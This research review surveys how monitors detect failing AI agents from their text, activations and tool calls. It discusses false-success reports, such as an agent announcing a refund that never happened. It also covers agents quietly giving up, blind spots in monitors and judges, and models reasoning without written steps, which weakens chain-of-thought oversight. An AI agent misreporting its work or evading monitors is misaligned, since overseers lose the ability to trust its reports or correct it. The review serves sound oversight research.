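# Detecting failing AI agents from their text, their internal activations and their actions

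## How agents fail and where a monitor can look

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a customer database, and reading what they return. One attempt at a task is a run (papers also say trajectory or episode). Some runs fail without a crash or an error message, and the agent still ends with a fluent report. To catch these failures, researchers build monitors, which are programs that score a run for signs of failure during or after the run. A monitor can use the text the agent writes, the activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it produces that text) or the pattern of tool calls. Most of the experiments that compare these signals date from 2026.

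### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, keeps its history and decides when to stop. The smallest of the eleven harnesses, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines long. It consists of a loop over a single command-line tool, with limits on cost and steps.

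OpenAI's coding agent Codex is built around a similar loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through it. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness puts the request into a prompt and queries the model. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The reasoning, tool call and output make up one step. The literature calls them thought, action and observation. In the 120 runs that *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) examines, agents took 2,822 such steps, about 24 per run.

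The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. In this case, the model writes that it has added the diagram, and Codex hands control back to the user whether or not the README now contains one.

| Signal | What the README run leaves behind | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reasoning or a summary of it, the file contents, the closing message | The transcript |
| Actions | Tool name, arguments, result and order of each call | The harness's log |
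| Activations | One vector per token at every layer of the network | The memory of the server that runs the model, for a moment |

An outsider may see less text than the table suggests. OpenAI's interface returns the model's raw reasoning in encrypted form with a readable summary, so a monitor outside the company can read only the summary.

### Kinds of failure

Suppose the agent reads the README and then stops without adding the diagram. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this an omission: the agent stops while the goal is still within reach. A harmful action, by contrast, is a step that puts the goal out of reach, such as overwriting the only copy of the README with just a diagram. Both are silent failures if the run produces no error or crash. A monitor can look for the step where a harmful action happened, but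 an omission consists of steps the agent never took, and the steps it did take look like ordinary work. If the agent also says that the diagram is in place, the run is a false success.

An agent can also get stuck, printing the same file again and again. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, lists this as a step loop, alongside premature termination. Repetition is easy to count, but some runs that contain it still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports how often this happened for an agent in three text-based environments. It counts a step as repeated when the agent executes the same action in the same state at least three times. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 44 of 134 runs contained a repeated step, and 14 of those 44 succeeded. In a map-reading game, 64 of 100 runs contained one, and only 3 of those 64 succeeded. In a cooking game, 7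 of the 51 runs with a repeated step succeeded. A loop is therefore strong evidence of failure in the map-reading game but weak evidence in ALFWorld.

Sometimes the fault lies in what a tool returns. The agent may receive a garbled reply, or a well-formed but false figure, and then process it correctly. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, observes that such corruption changes the data without changing the behaviour. A plausible wrong number looks just like a right one in the log, and only a comparison with an outside source can expose it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found across 900 runs that irrelevant, distracting material in the context also led models into wrong reasoning.

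The last kind of failure depends on the harness, because only some harnesses require the agent to call a special tool to submit its work. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026) calls a run "wandering" when a probe classifies the work as done but the agent never calls that tool and exhausts its budget.

These categories overlap, since a wandering agent may also loop. They still give some reason to expect that no single signal will detect all of them. Repeated actions should reveal a loop, for example, but an agent can omit a step without repeating anything.

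### The residual stream and linear probes

A transformer, the network design behind these models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of such networks, describes how. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, a small network that works on one token at a time. Both take their input from the vector and add their output back to it:

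h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it is a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of 32 layers. A transcript of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 million numbers, and a monitor has to pick out a small part of them.

Building a probe first requires choosing a layer, and then a token or a way of pooling over tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tries the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token and several weighted averages. For agents, Naagarajan and Streif use the last token of the prompt, just before the agent acts, because every step includes that point whatever the agent does next. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, use the last token of the action the agent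 has just written.

A linear probe turns the chosen vector h into a probability of failure:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The number b shifts this sum. A final value of 0 gives p = 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.88 and a value of −2 gives 0.12. The list w is also a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

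Training needs runs with known outcomes, where y = 1 marks a failure and y = 0 a success. A standard procedure, logistic regression, looks for the w and b that make the following sum over the training runs as small as possible:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The second keeps the weights small, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples can fit chance patterns in the sample. Training the probe does not change the language model. Ruan and colleagues trained their probes this way on 800 runs for each pair of model and environment. They split the data by task, so the probe that scored each run had not been trained on any run of the same task. Otherwise, a probe could just learn which tasks are hard.

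Probing began as a diagnostic method and was later adapted for safety monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this history, tracing probing to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 on what a simple linear classifier can recover from the inside of a frozen network. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states formally that once a monitor has everything that went into an activation, the activation adds no information about the outcome, so an ideal reader of the text would do at least as well as a probe. A probe can still beat an actual text monitor, because actual monitors learn from limited data and the network may already have computed something that a small text classifier would need far more examples to find. When a probe wins, the result shows that the information was easier to extract from the activations, not that the model was hiding anything.

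A text monitor works with any model, including one behind a commercial interface, and action statistics need only the harness's log. A probe needs either the model's weights, which many operators do not have, or a server set up to capture activations. With the weights, an engineer can run a saved transcript through the model again and collect the activations afterwards, as Ruan and colleagues did. Live capture is harder. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that serving engines such as vLLM process tokens from many users in one batch and rearrange the batch at every step, so the monitoring software must keep working out which row belongs to which request. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, the obvious place to read a layer's output holds only the MLP output, not the residual stream, so a probe there would score the wrong vector without raising an error. Dubey, whose monitors use only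 logs, concedes that activations are the better signal for anyone who holds the weights.

### Action statistics and tool entropy

The simplest action statistics are counts. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) defines the tool error rate as the fraction of tool results with an error status. It also reduces each action to a normalised signature and treats repeated or alternating signatures as evidence of a loop.

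Tool entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its calls over its tools. If p is the share of calls that go to one tool, then

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum over all tools that the agent used. Take 20 calls. If the agent called two tools 10 times each, both shares are 0.5 and H = −2 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.69. If it called four tools 6, 5, 5 and 4 times, the shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the four terms are 0.36, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.32, and H = 1.38. These values are in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, in which the same two runs score 1.00 and 1.99. An agent that calls only one tool scores zero.

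The formula ignores the order of calls and their arguments. Ten calls to read ten different files count the same as ten calls to read one file, although the first may be research and the second a loop. Mini-SWE-Agent has only one tool, so its entropy is zero in every run unless the monitor looks at the commands inside the calls. Arigbabu (2026) notes in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* that low entropy can mean focus or rigidity, and high entropy can mean exploration or indecision. In a demonstration on synthetic runs, an agent that could only search had a tool entropy of zero and succeeded 72% of the time, while one that could search and run code had 0.72 bits and succeeded 61% of the time. A monitor therefore has to compare an agent with its own normal runs on similar work.

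### From a score to an alarm

Probes, text classifiers and action statistics all yield a score, and the usual summary of a score's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random failed run scores above a random successful one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a failed run and S⁻ that of a successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successful runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. When the runs come from many different tasks, a high value may reflect only the difficulty of the tasks, which is why some studies compute a within-task AUROC from repeated attempts at the same one.

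A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Recall is the share of failed runs that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that do. (Ruan and colleagues instead use "recall" for the share of successful runs that their monitor does not flag.) Lead time is the number of steps between the first alarm and the end of the run. A monitor can always increase lead time by raising alarms early and often, so lead time means little without the false-positive rate.

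A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Gao tested whether an activation monitor could predict that an agent would follow instructions planted in tool results, using the AgentDojo benchmark. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. AUROC averages over all pairs of runs, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless runs with the highest scores.

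Checking a run repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a successful run checked n times is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per check, that is about 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks on the same run tend to give similar results, which can lower the probability, but an operator has to measure the false-alarm rate over whole runs to know by how much.

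The rarer failures are, the larger the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor has 60% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It flags 30 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 successes, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 24%. If just 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor gives 6 true alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 6%. Naagarajan and Streif report almost the same figures for their detector at a 10% false-positive rate, with a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do.

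This problem can be easy to miss in research data, because agents in experiments often fail most of the time. In the main test set of Naagarajan and Streif, 596 of 660 runs are failures, so the monitor with 60% recall would have a precision of about 98%. If only 5% of runs failed, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3% for half of its alarms to be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, and advise against using it to replace that review.

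## Agents that report success when the task is not done

In a false success, the agent writes that the work is finished when it is not, so its text is misleading evidence for a monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether an LLM judge can identify such runs, collected from two benchmarks. The judge is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. In one airline run, the agent told the customer that the reservation was "successfully updated" and that a $686 refund had gone to the card, but the database showed neither change. In a retail run, the agent confirmed a return request that did not exist.

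### Checking the claim against the database

The airline and retail runs come from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and changes records through tools. At the end, a program compares the environment's state with the state the task calls for and scores the run 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Advani took 9,876 graded runs by eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 scored 0.

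That score does not show what the agent told the customer, so Advani sorted the failed runs by their closing messages, using two sets of search patterns. One set matches claims of success such as "successfully" or "all set", and the other matches admissions of failure such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Advani counted the 616 runs that matched only the claims as false successes and the 753 that matched only the admissions as honest failures. The other 361 runs matched both sets or neither. Human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

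This rule can count a true report as a false success, because the score covers the whole task while the patterns match only wording. For example, an agent that issues the refund it announces but gets another part of the task wrong counts as a false success.

AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music. Its agents finish by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database, so identifying claims of success requires no search patterns. Automatic tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state, and a false success is a run with the status "success" that fails these tests. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data because they write "success" whenever they finish. He also excluded runs that stopped without writing a status.

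### How common false success is

Of the 1,879 remaining AppWorld failures, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes. The two agent designs that Advani kept also produced 1,042 runs that stopped without a status. If all of those failed too, the share would drop to 49%. On tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom.

The share of failures that agents report as successes also depends heavily on the model. On tau2-bench, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, which used older models, it ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so false successes made up only about 6% of all runs on that benchmark.

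How often failing agents claim success varies with the task. On AppWorld, 94.5% of failures in Spotify tasks were false successes, against 65.2% in Amazon tasks. According to Advani, this is because Spotify tasks mostly involve reading data, so an agent can plausibly claim to be done without having changed anything, while Amazon tasks require an order or payment. False successes also made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, where agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

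The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the state independently of the agent. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one domain of this kind and it contained 15 false successes.

Newer models still falsely claim success. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents control of simulated robot arms in 30 tasks and scored the physical outcome separately from what the agent declared. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again.

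### Why LLM judges miss it

Advani tested five judges on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The failure score was 1 minus the confidence if the judge answered "completed", and the confidence itself otherwise.

Judges were tested with five prompting strategies. Three varied what the judge saw: the whole transcript, the transcript without the closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool calls and results. The other two gave the judge a checklist of completion criteria or an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. In an extra test, three judges received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

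| Prompting strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Requests and tools only | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
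| With task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination got above 0.65, and many were close to guessing. To find out why, Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge that recognised failure equally well in each would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the honest failure received the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. For the three judges in which Advani measured the gap, runs with claim wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 lower on failure than runs with admission wording. The judges thus treat the closing words that mislead the customer as evidence of completion.

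Still, the agent's closing message explains only part of the judges' errors. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs, about a quarter. Removing the closing messages raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the agent wrote did not help more. Without that text, a judge has to work out from scattered tool results whether the final state is right, and these judges could rarely do so even when they had the task specification.

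A judge may do better when it can see the final state directly. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last camera frames that the robot agent had received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures measure recall, so a judge that rejected every claim would score 100%. They still suggest that the agents often had the evidence of failure and did not use it.

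Advani's AppWorld result, in which the best of three judges had an AUROC of 0.54, is harder to interpret. All 200 runs in that test had failed, half as false successes and half as honest failures. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it saw only the agent's calls, and 0.274 when it also saw the task and a reminder that read-only calls cannot change anything. It tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures, although these runs had no closing message to mislead it. Advani attributes this to a tendency to treat long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completed work.

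### Detectors built from word counts

As an alternative, Advani trained small classifiers on runs with known outcomes. Two of them represent a transcript by its words and word pairs, weighted by a method called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the weight of a phrase in a run is

weight = (1 + log f) × log(N / n)

where f is how often the phrase occurs in the run, N is the number of runs and n is the number of runs that contain it. A phrase that appears in nearly every run gets almost no weight. One classifier applies logistic regression to these weights and another, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. The third, DeBERTa, is a language model with 184 million parameters that Advani fine-tuned on the transcripts.

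On tau2-bench tasks that were absent from training, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.825 for XGBoost and 0.827 for DeBERTa, a larger network. XGBoost averaged 0.913 on runs by model families it had not seen in training. Classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70 because they depend on the vocabulary of a domain. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, logistic regression recovered to 0.827.

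The labelling may partly explain why word counts work even though a true success can end just as confidently. False successes had to match the claim patterns and true successes did not, so a classifier can score better just by recognising the patterns. "Has been" and "successfully" are among XGBoost's strongest features. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. A detector without access to the closing message still reached 0.924. But these figures appear to come from a random split rather than a split by task, so the classifier may have partly learned which tasks are hard, and the 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks is the safer estimate.

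The paper's comparison of detector and judge in practical use needs a correction. When each flags the 10% of runs it finds most suspicious, Advani reports that XGBoost catches 72% of false successes with 50% precision, while the best judge catches 13% with 58% precision. These numbers also determine how common false successes were in each sample:

share of false successes = precision × flag rate / recall

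This gives 7% for the detector's sample and 45% for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect monitor can catch at most 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The claim that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes therefore overstates the difference. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, and the detector still scored higher on the judges' evaluation set, with 0.834 against 0.640. It is also much faster, taking about one millisecond per run compared with four seconds for a judge.

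On AppWorld, XGBoost scored 0.953 using only the sequence of calls. Many reads with no change before the end predicted a false success, and repeated attempts to place an order predicted an admitted failure. The data contained only failed runs, so the classifier separates agents that claim success from agents that admit failure, which an operator could do by reading the status field. The score therefore doesn't measure how well call sequences separate failures from successes.

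### PrefixGuard and its typed steps

Advani's detectors score a run after it has ended. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on whole traces to score every prefix (the run up to the current step), so that it can warn before the run ends.

Raw traces vary widely between agents, from a browser agent's clicks and page addresses to a coding agent's commands and their output. PrefixGuard first has a language model examine sample traces and write an adapter, a fixed, deterministic program that sorts each raw step into the same set of typed fields. No language model runs once the monitor is in use. TF-IDF turns each typed step into a vector, and a trained layer assigns the step to one of a limited number of event symbols. A small sequence model, either a GRU (a type of recurrent network) or a transformer, then takes the events so far as input and outputs a risk score.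 Training requires only the final outcomes, not labels for individual steps.

Huang and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one ranks all prefixes by risk and averages the precision at each prefix that should have raised a warning. Suppose 2 of 10 prefixes should raise a warning and the monitor ranks them first and fourth. The precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the AUPRC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of roughly the share of prefixes that should raise a warning, here 0.2, whereas it gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of that share. AUPRC values from benchmarks with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

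| Monitor | WebArena (web browsing) | tau2-bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.407 | 0.302 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| GRU on raw text | 0.871 | 0.554 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| PrefixGuard, GRU | 0.900 | 0.696 | 0.533 | 0.557 |
| PrefixGuard, transformer | 0.892 | 0.710 | 0.478 | 0.555 |

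The best PrefixGuard monitors beat the best raw-text monitors by 0.137 on average, with most of that gain coming from the three benchmarks other than WebArena. On WebArena, a GRU trained on raw text already scored 0.871, so learning from outcomes mattered much more there than the typed fields did. The judges again did poorly, though they had no training examples and had to predict a failure that might not have happened yet.

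Huang and colleagues also built a simpler version of the monitor that moves between a limited number of states, so that a person can inspect it. On WebArena, a state that matched repeated clicking without typing had a failure risk of 0.518, while one that matched pressing the back button five times had a risk of 0.085. Here too, repetition alone is a poor warning sign, and the monitor has to take into account what the agent is repeating.

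High AUPRC did not translate into early warnings. With a false-alarm rate of about 8% on WebArena, the monitor flagged 28.7% of failed runs, and only 0.7% early. On tau2-bench, at about 9%, it flagged 97.9%, of which most came late, with early warnings for 19.2% of failed runs. Part of the reason is that some prefixes contain no sign of the coming failure. If r is the share of prefixes that should raise a warning, and only a fraction π of those contain visible evidence, then no monitor can exceed

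AUPRC ≤ π + r(1 − π)² / (1 − πr) + [rπ(1 − π)(1 − r) / (1 − πr)²] × ln(1 / (πr))

The first term comes from the prefixes with visible evidence, which an ideal monitor ranks at the top. The other two come from the remaining warning prefixes, which the monitor can only rank at random among the harmless ones. With r = 0.2 and π = 0.5, the limit is about 0.67. No model can exceed this limit without a more informative trace.

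### How informative visible reasoning still is

The most obvious way to make a trace more informative is to include the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read this reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. But when an agent falsely reports success, its reasoning can mislead in the same way as its closing message. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench, wrote long reasoning before its false claims. Advani read this reasoning and found that the model gave reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

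Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, had found that the length of task models can do without written reasoning doubled roughly every year.

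This trend seems to follow from ordinary progress in training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's training process and found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and lowering it is a central aim of the first stage of training. Wang and colleagues call unwritten reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

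None of these studies measured false success, and even when an agent doesn't write out its reasoning, a tool result may still show that its claim of success is false. Unwritten reasoning is also a different problem from the one Advani found. The judges on tau2-bench had the tool results, and some had the task specification, so a better judge might have done better with the same text, but no monitor can read reasoning that the model never wrote. Developers may be able to slow the trend, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to keep their reasoning informative made them easier to monitor. It is not yet known whether that gain lasts through further training.

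## Customer-service agents that give up quietly

An agent can also fail without claiming success. In one airline run, a customer needed a reservation changed. The agent looked up the customer's details, then transferred them to a human without making the change. No tool returned an error, and the conversation ended politely. Naagarajan and Streif collected such runs in a corpus called SILENT-Bench and used it to compare monitors that read activations, text and actions.

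Newer agents also stop early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as patient advocates, 1,053 runs ended with the work incomplete. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called the finish tool while required work was still open. Only 219 reached the action limit.

### The runs in SILENT-Bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) published the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks that SILENT-Bench reuses. The benchmark, tau-bench, preceded tau2-bench and works in much the same way. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The run succeeds only if the return is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

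In the main corpus, Llama-3.1-8B attempted each of the 165 tasks four times, while another open model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the customer. The agent succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs and 18 of 460 retail runs. Naagarajan and Streif call these 64 successes trusted runs, because an operator could recognise them from later outcomes. They also use an older corpus of 165 runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer and the agent succeeded 21 times.

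Some of the successes may be less meaningful than they look, because a few tasks require no change to the database, such as a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Over 660 runs, that would come to about 104 successes, more than Llama achieved. In some trusted runs, the agent may therefore have given up on a task that needed no action, and the transcript can look just like that of an omission.

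### Measuring distance from successful runs

An ordinary probe learns from both failed and successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif's detector learns only from successful ones. At every step, it takes the residual-stream vector h at the last layer, which did best in their tests, and at the last token before the agent acts. For Llama-3.1-8B, h has d = 4,096 entries. For each entry i, the detector computes the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ over all steps of the trusted runs. The distance of a new step from normal operation is

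z = √[ (1/d) Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

If the vector had only four entries, lying 0.5, −1, 2 and 1 standard deviations from their means, the squares would average 1.56 and z would be the square root of that, 1.25. Ordinary steps of successful runs tend to score around 1, because z = 1 when every entry lies exactly one standard deviation from its mean.

A run's score is the largest z among its steps, so a single abnormal step can raise the alarm however many normal steps surround it. But a longer run has more chances to produce a high value, so the score partly measures length.

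The operator sets the alarm threshold by choosing a false-positive rate. At 10%, the threshold is the score that about 6 of the 64 trusted runs exceed. Naagarajan and Streif call the method label-free because the calculation uses no failed runs, but the operator still has to know which runs succeeded.

Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the reference before scoring it, because a run that helps define what is normal looks more normal than it should. This exclusion matters for small samples. On the older corpus, the AUROC was 0.842 when successes stayed in their own reference and 0.781 when they were left out.

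The correction also affects a claim about labels. Naagarajan and Streif report that a probe trained on both successes and failures did worse than the distance, scoring 0.793 against 0.842. But they tested the probe on runs outside its training data, so it should be compared with the distance's corrected score of 0.781. The two then did about equally well, and 21 successes are too few to show which is better.

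### Comparison with simpler monitors

The simplest alternatives use the number of steps in a run or the length of its transcript. Cycle detection looks for repeated tool calls, repeated transitions between tools and similar text in separate steps. The text-embedding method uses a small language model to turn the agent's messages into one vector per run, then measures how far this vector is from the average for trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, as the judge and gave it the full transcript.

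| Signal | AUROC, all runs | 95% interval | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal distance | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

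The internal distance beat transcript length and the text embedding in tests that Naagarajan and Streif specified in advance (p < 0.001 for both). They planned no such test against step count, which came closest. On airline runs, step count was only 0.014 behind, so an operator with only a log would lose little by using step count instead. The advantage of activations is much larger on retail runs, but that estimate is based on 18 successes.

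Cycle detection did poorly because an agent that gives up has little reason to repeat itself. The detector's repeated-action counter found repetition in only 27% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones. A search for phrases typical of giving up scored 0.594, so the wording of the hand-off does not explain the activation result either.

The judge classified almost every run as a failure. When Naagarajan and Streif prompted it for a score from 0 to 100, it gave 100 to 640 of the 660 runs. They then used the probability it assigned to a failure verdict, which produced the 0.433 in the table. This probability averaged 0.937 for failed runs and 0.955 for successful ones. The test covers one judge and one prompt, though none of the judges Advani tested got above 0.65 either.

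### Length, task difficulty and visible errors

Naagarajan and Streif measured how much of each score came from transcript length by fitting a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of length, then computing the AUROC from the residuals. The internal distance's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its margin over chance (0.5). The text embedding's AUROC fell to 0.543.

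Failed airline runs tend to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs are slightly shorter. The internal distance did about equally well in both domains, so it must reflect something besides length.

The detector could still be picking up differences between tasks. If successful runs come mostly from tasks that need no database change, it can do well by recognising those tasks. A within-task AUROC would rule this out, but Naagarajan and Streif do not report one. Pooled and within-task AUROC can differ greatly. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a length baseline with a strong pooled AUROC scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks.

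Some failures also contain a tool error that an operator could find in the log without using activations. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items from an order with the made-up number #W0000000, and the tool returned an error because no such order existed. Naagarajan and Streif isolated the harder cases by pooling the older runs with additional airline runs and keeping only the 73 failures without a tool error. The internal distance scored 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720) at separating these failures from 62 successes. This is the best estimate for failures with no surface sign, and only modestly better than guessing. The text embedding scored 0.582 (interval 0.481 to 0.679), so the data do not show that activations are better than text on these runs.

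Agents that gave up were also harder to detect than agents that acted wrongly. On the older corpus, the internal distance scored 0.763 for failures in which the agent gave up and 0.902 for those in which it made a wrong call to change a record. The text embedding scored 0.750 and 0.938, respectively. All four values are somewhat too high because each successful run was included in the reference it was compared with.

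### Why the text score depends on the customer

The text embedding scored 0.805 on the older corpus but 0.551 on the main one. The two corpora differ in the model that plays the customer and in how the agent samples its words. To separate these causes, Naagarajan and Streif kept the older sampling method and replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B as the customer. The text score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the internal score rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. Changing the customer model was therefore enough to produce the drop in the text score.

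The embedding covers only the agent's own messages, so the customer affects it indirectly. For example, an agent has less to ask a customer who volunteers every detail at the start. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured such effects by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and using seven models as the customer. The choice of customer changed the average number of agent turns by 26%, and the average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In successful runs, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls when customers disclosed information too early. Runs with the same outcome can therefore have different transcripts depending on the customer, which changes what counts as normal for a text monitor.

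The customer's words are part of the prompt, so they affect the activations too. Naagarajan and Streif do not establish why the internal score stayed stable, but another of their experiments suggests a reason. When they added failed runs to the reference until these made up 30% of it, the text score fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the internal score went from 0.842 to 0.849. The internal reference averages over individual steps, and most steps of a failed run still look normal. The text reference has only one vector per run, so the distinctive wording of a hand-off influences it more.

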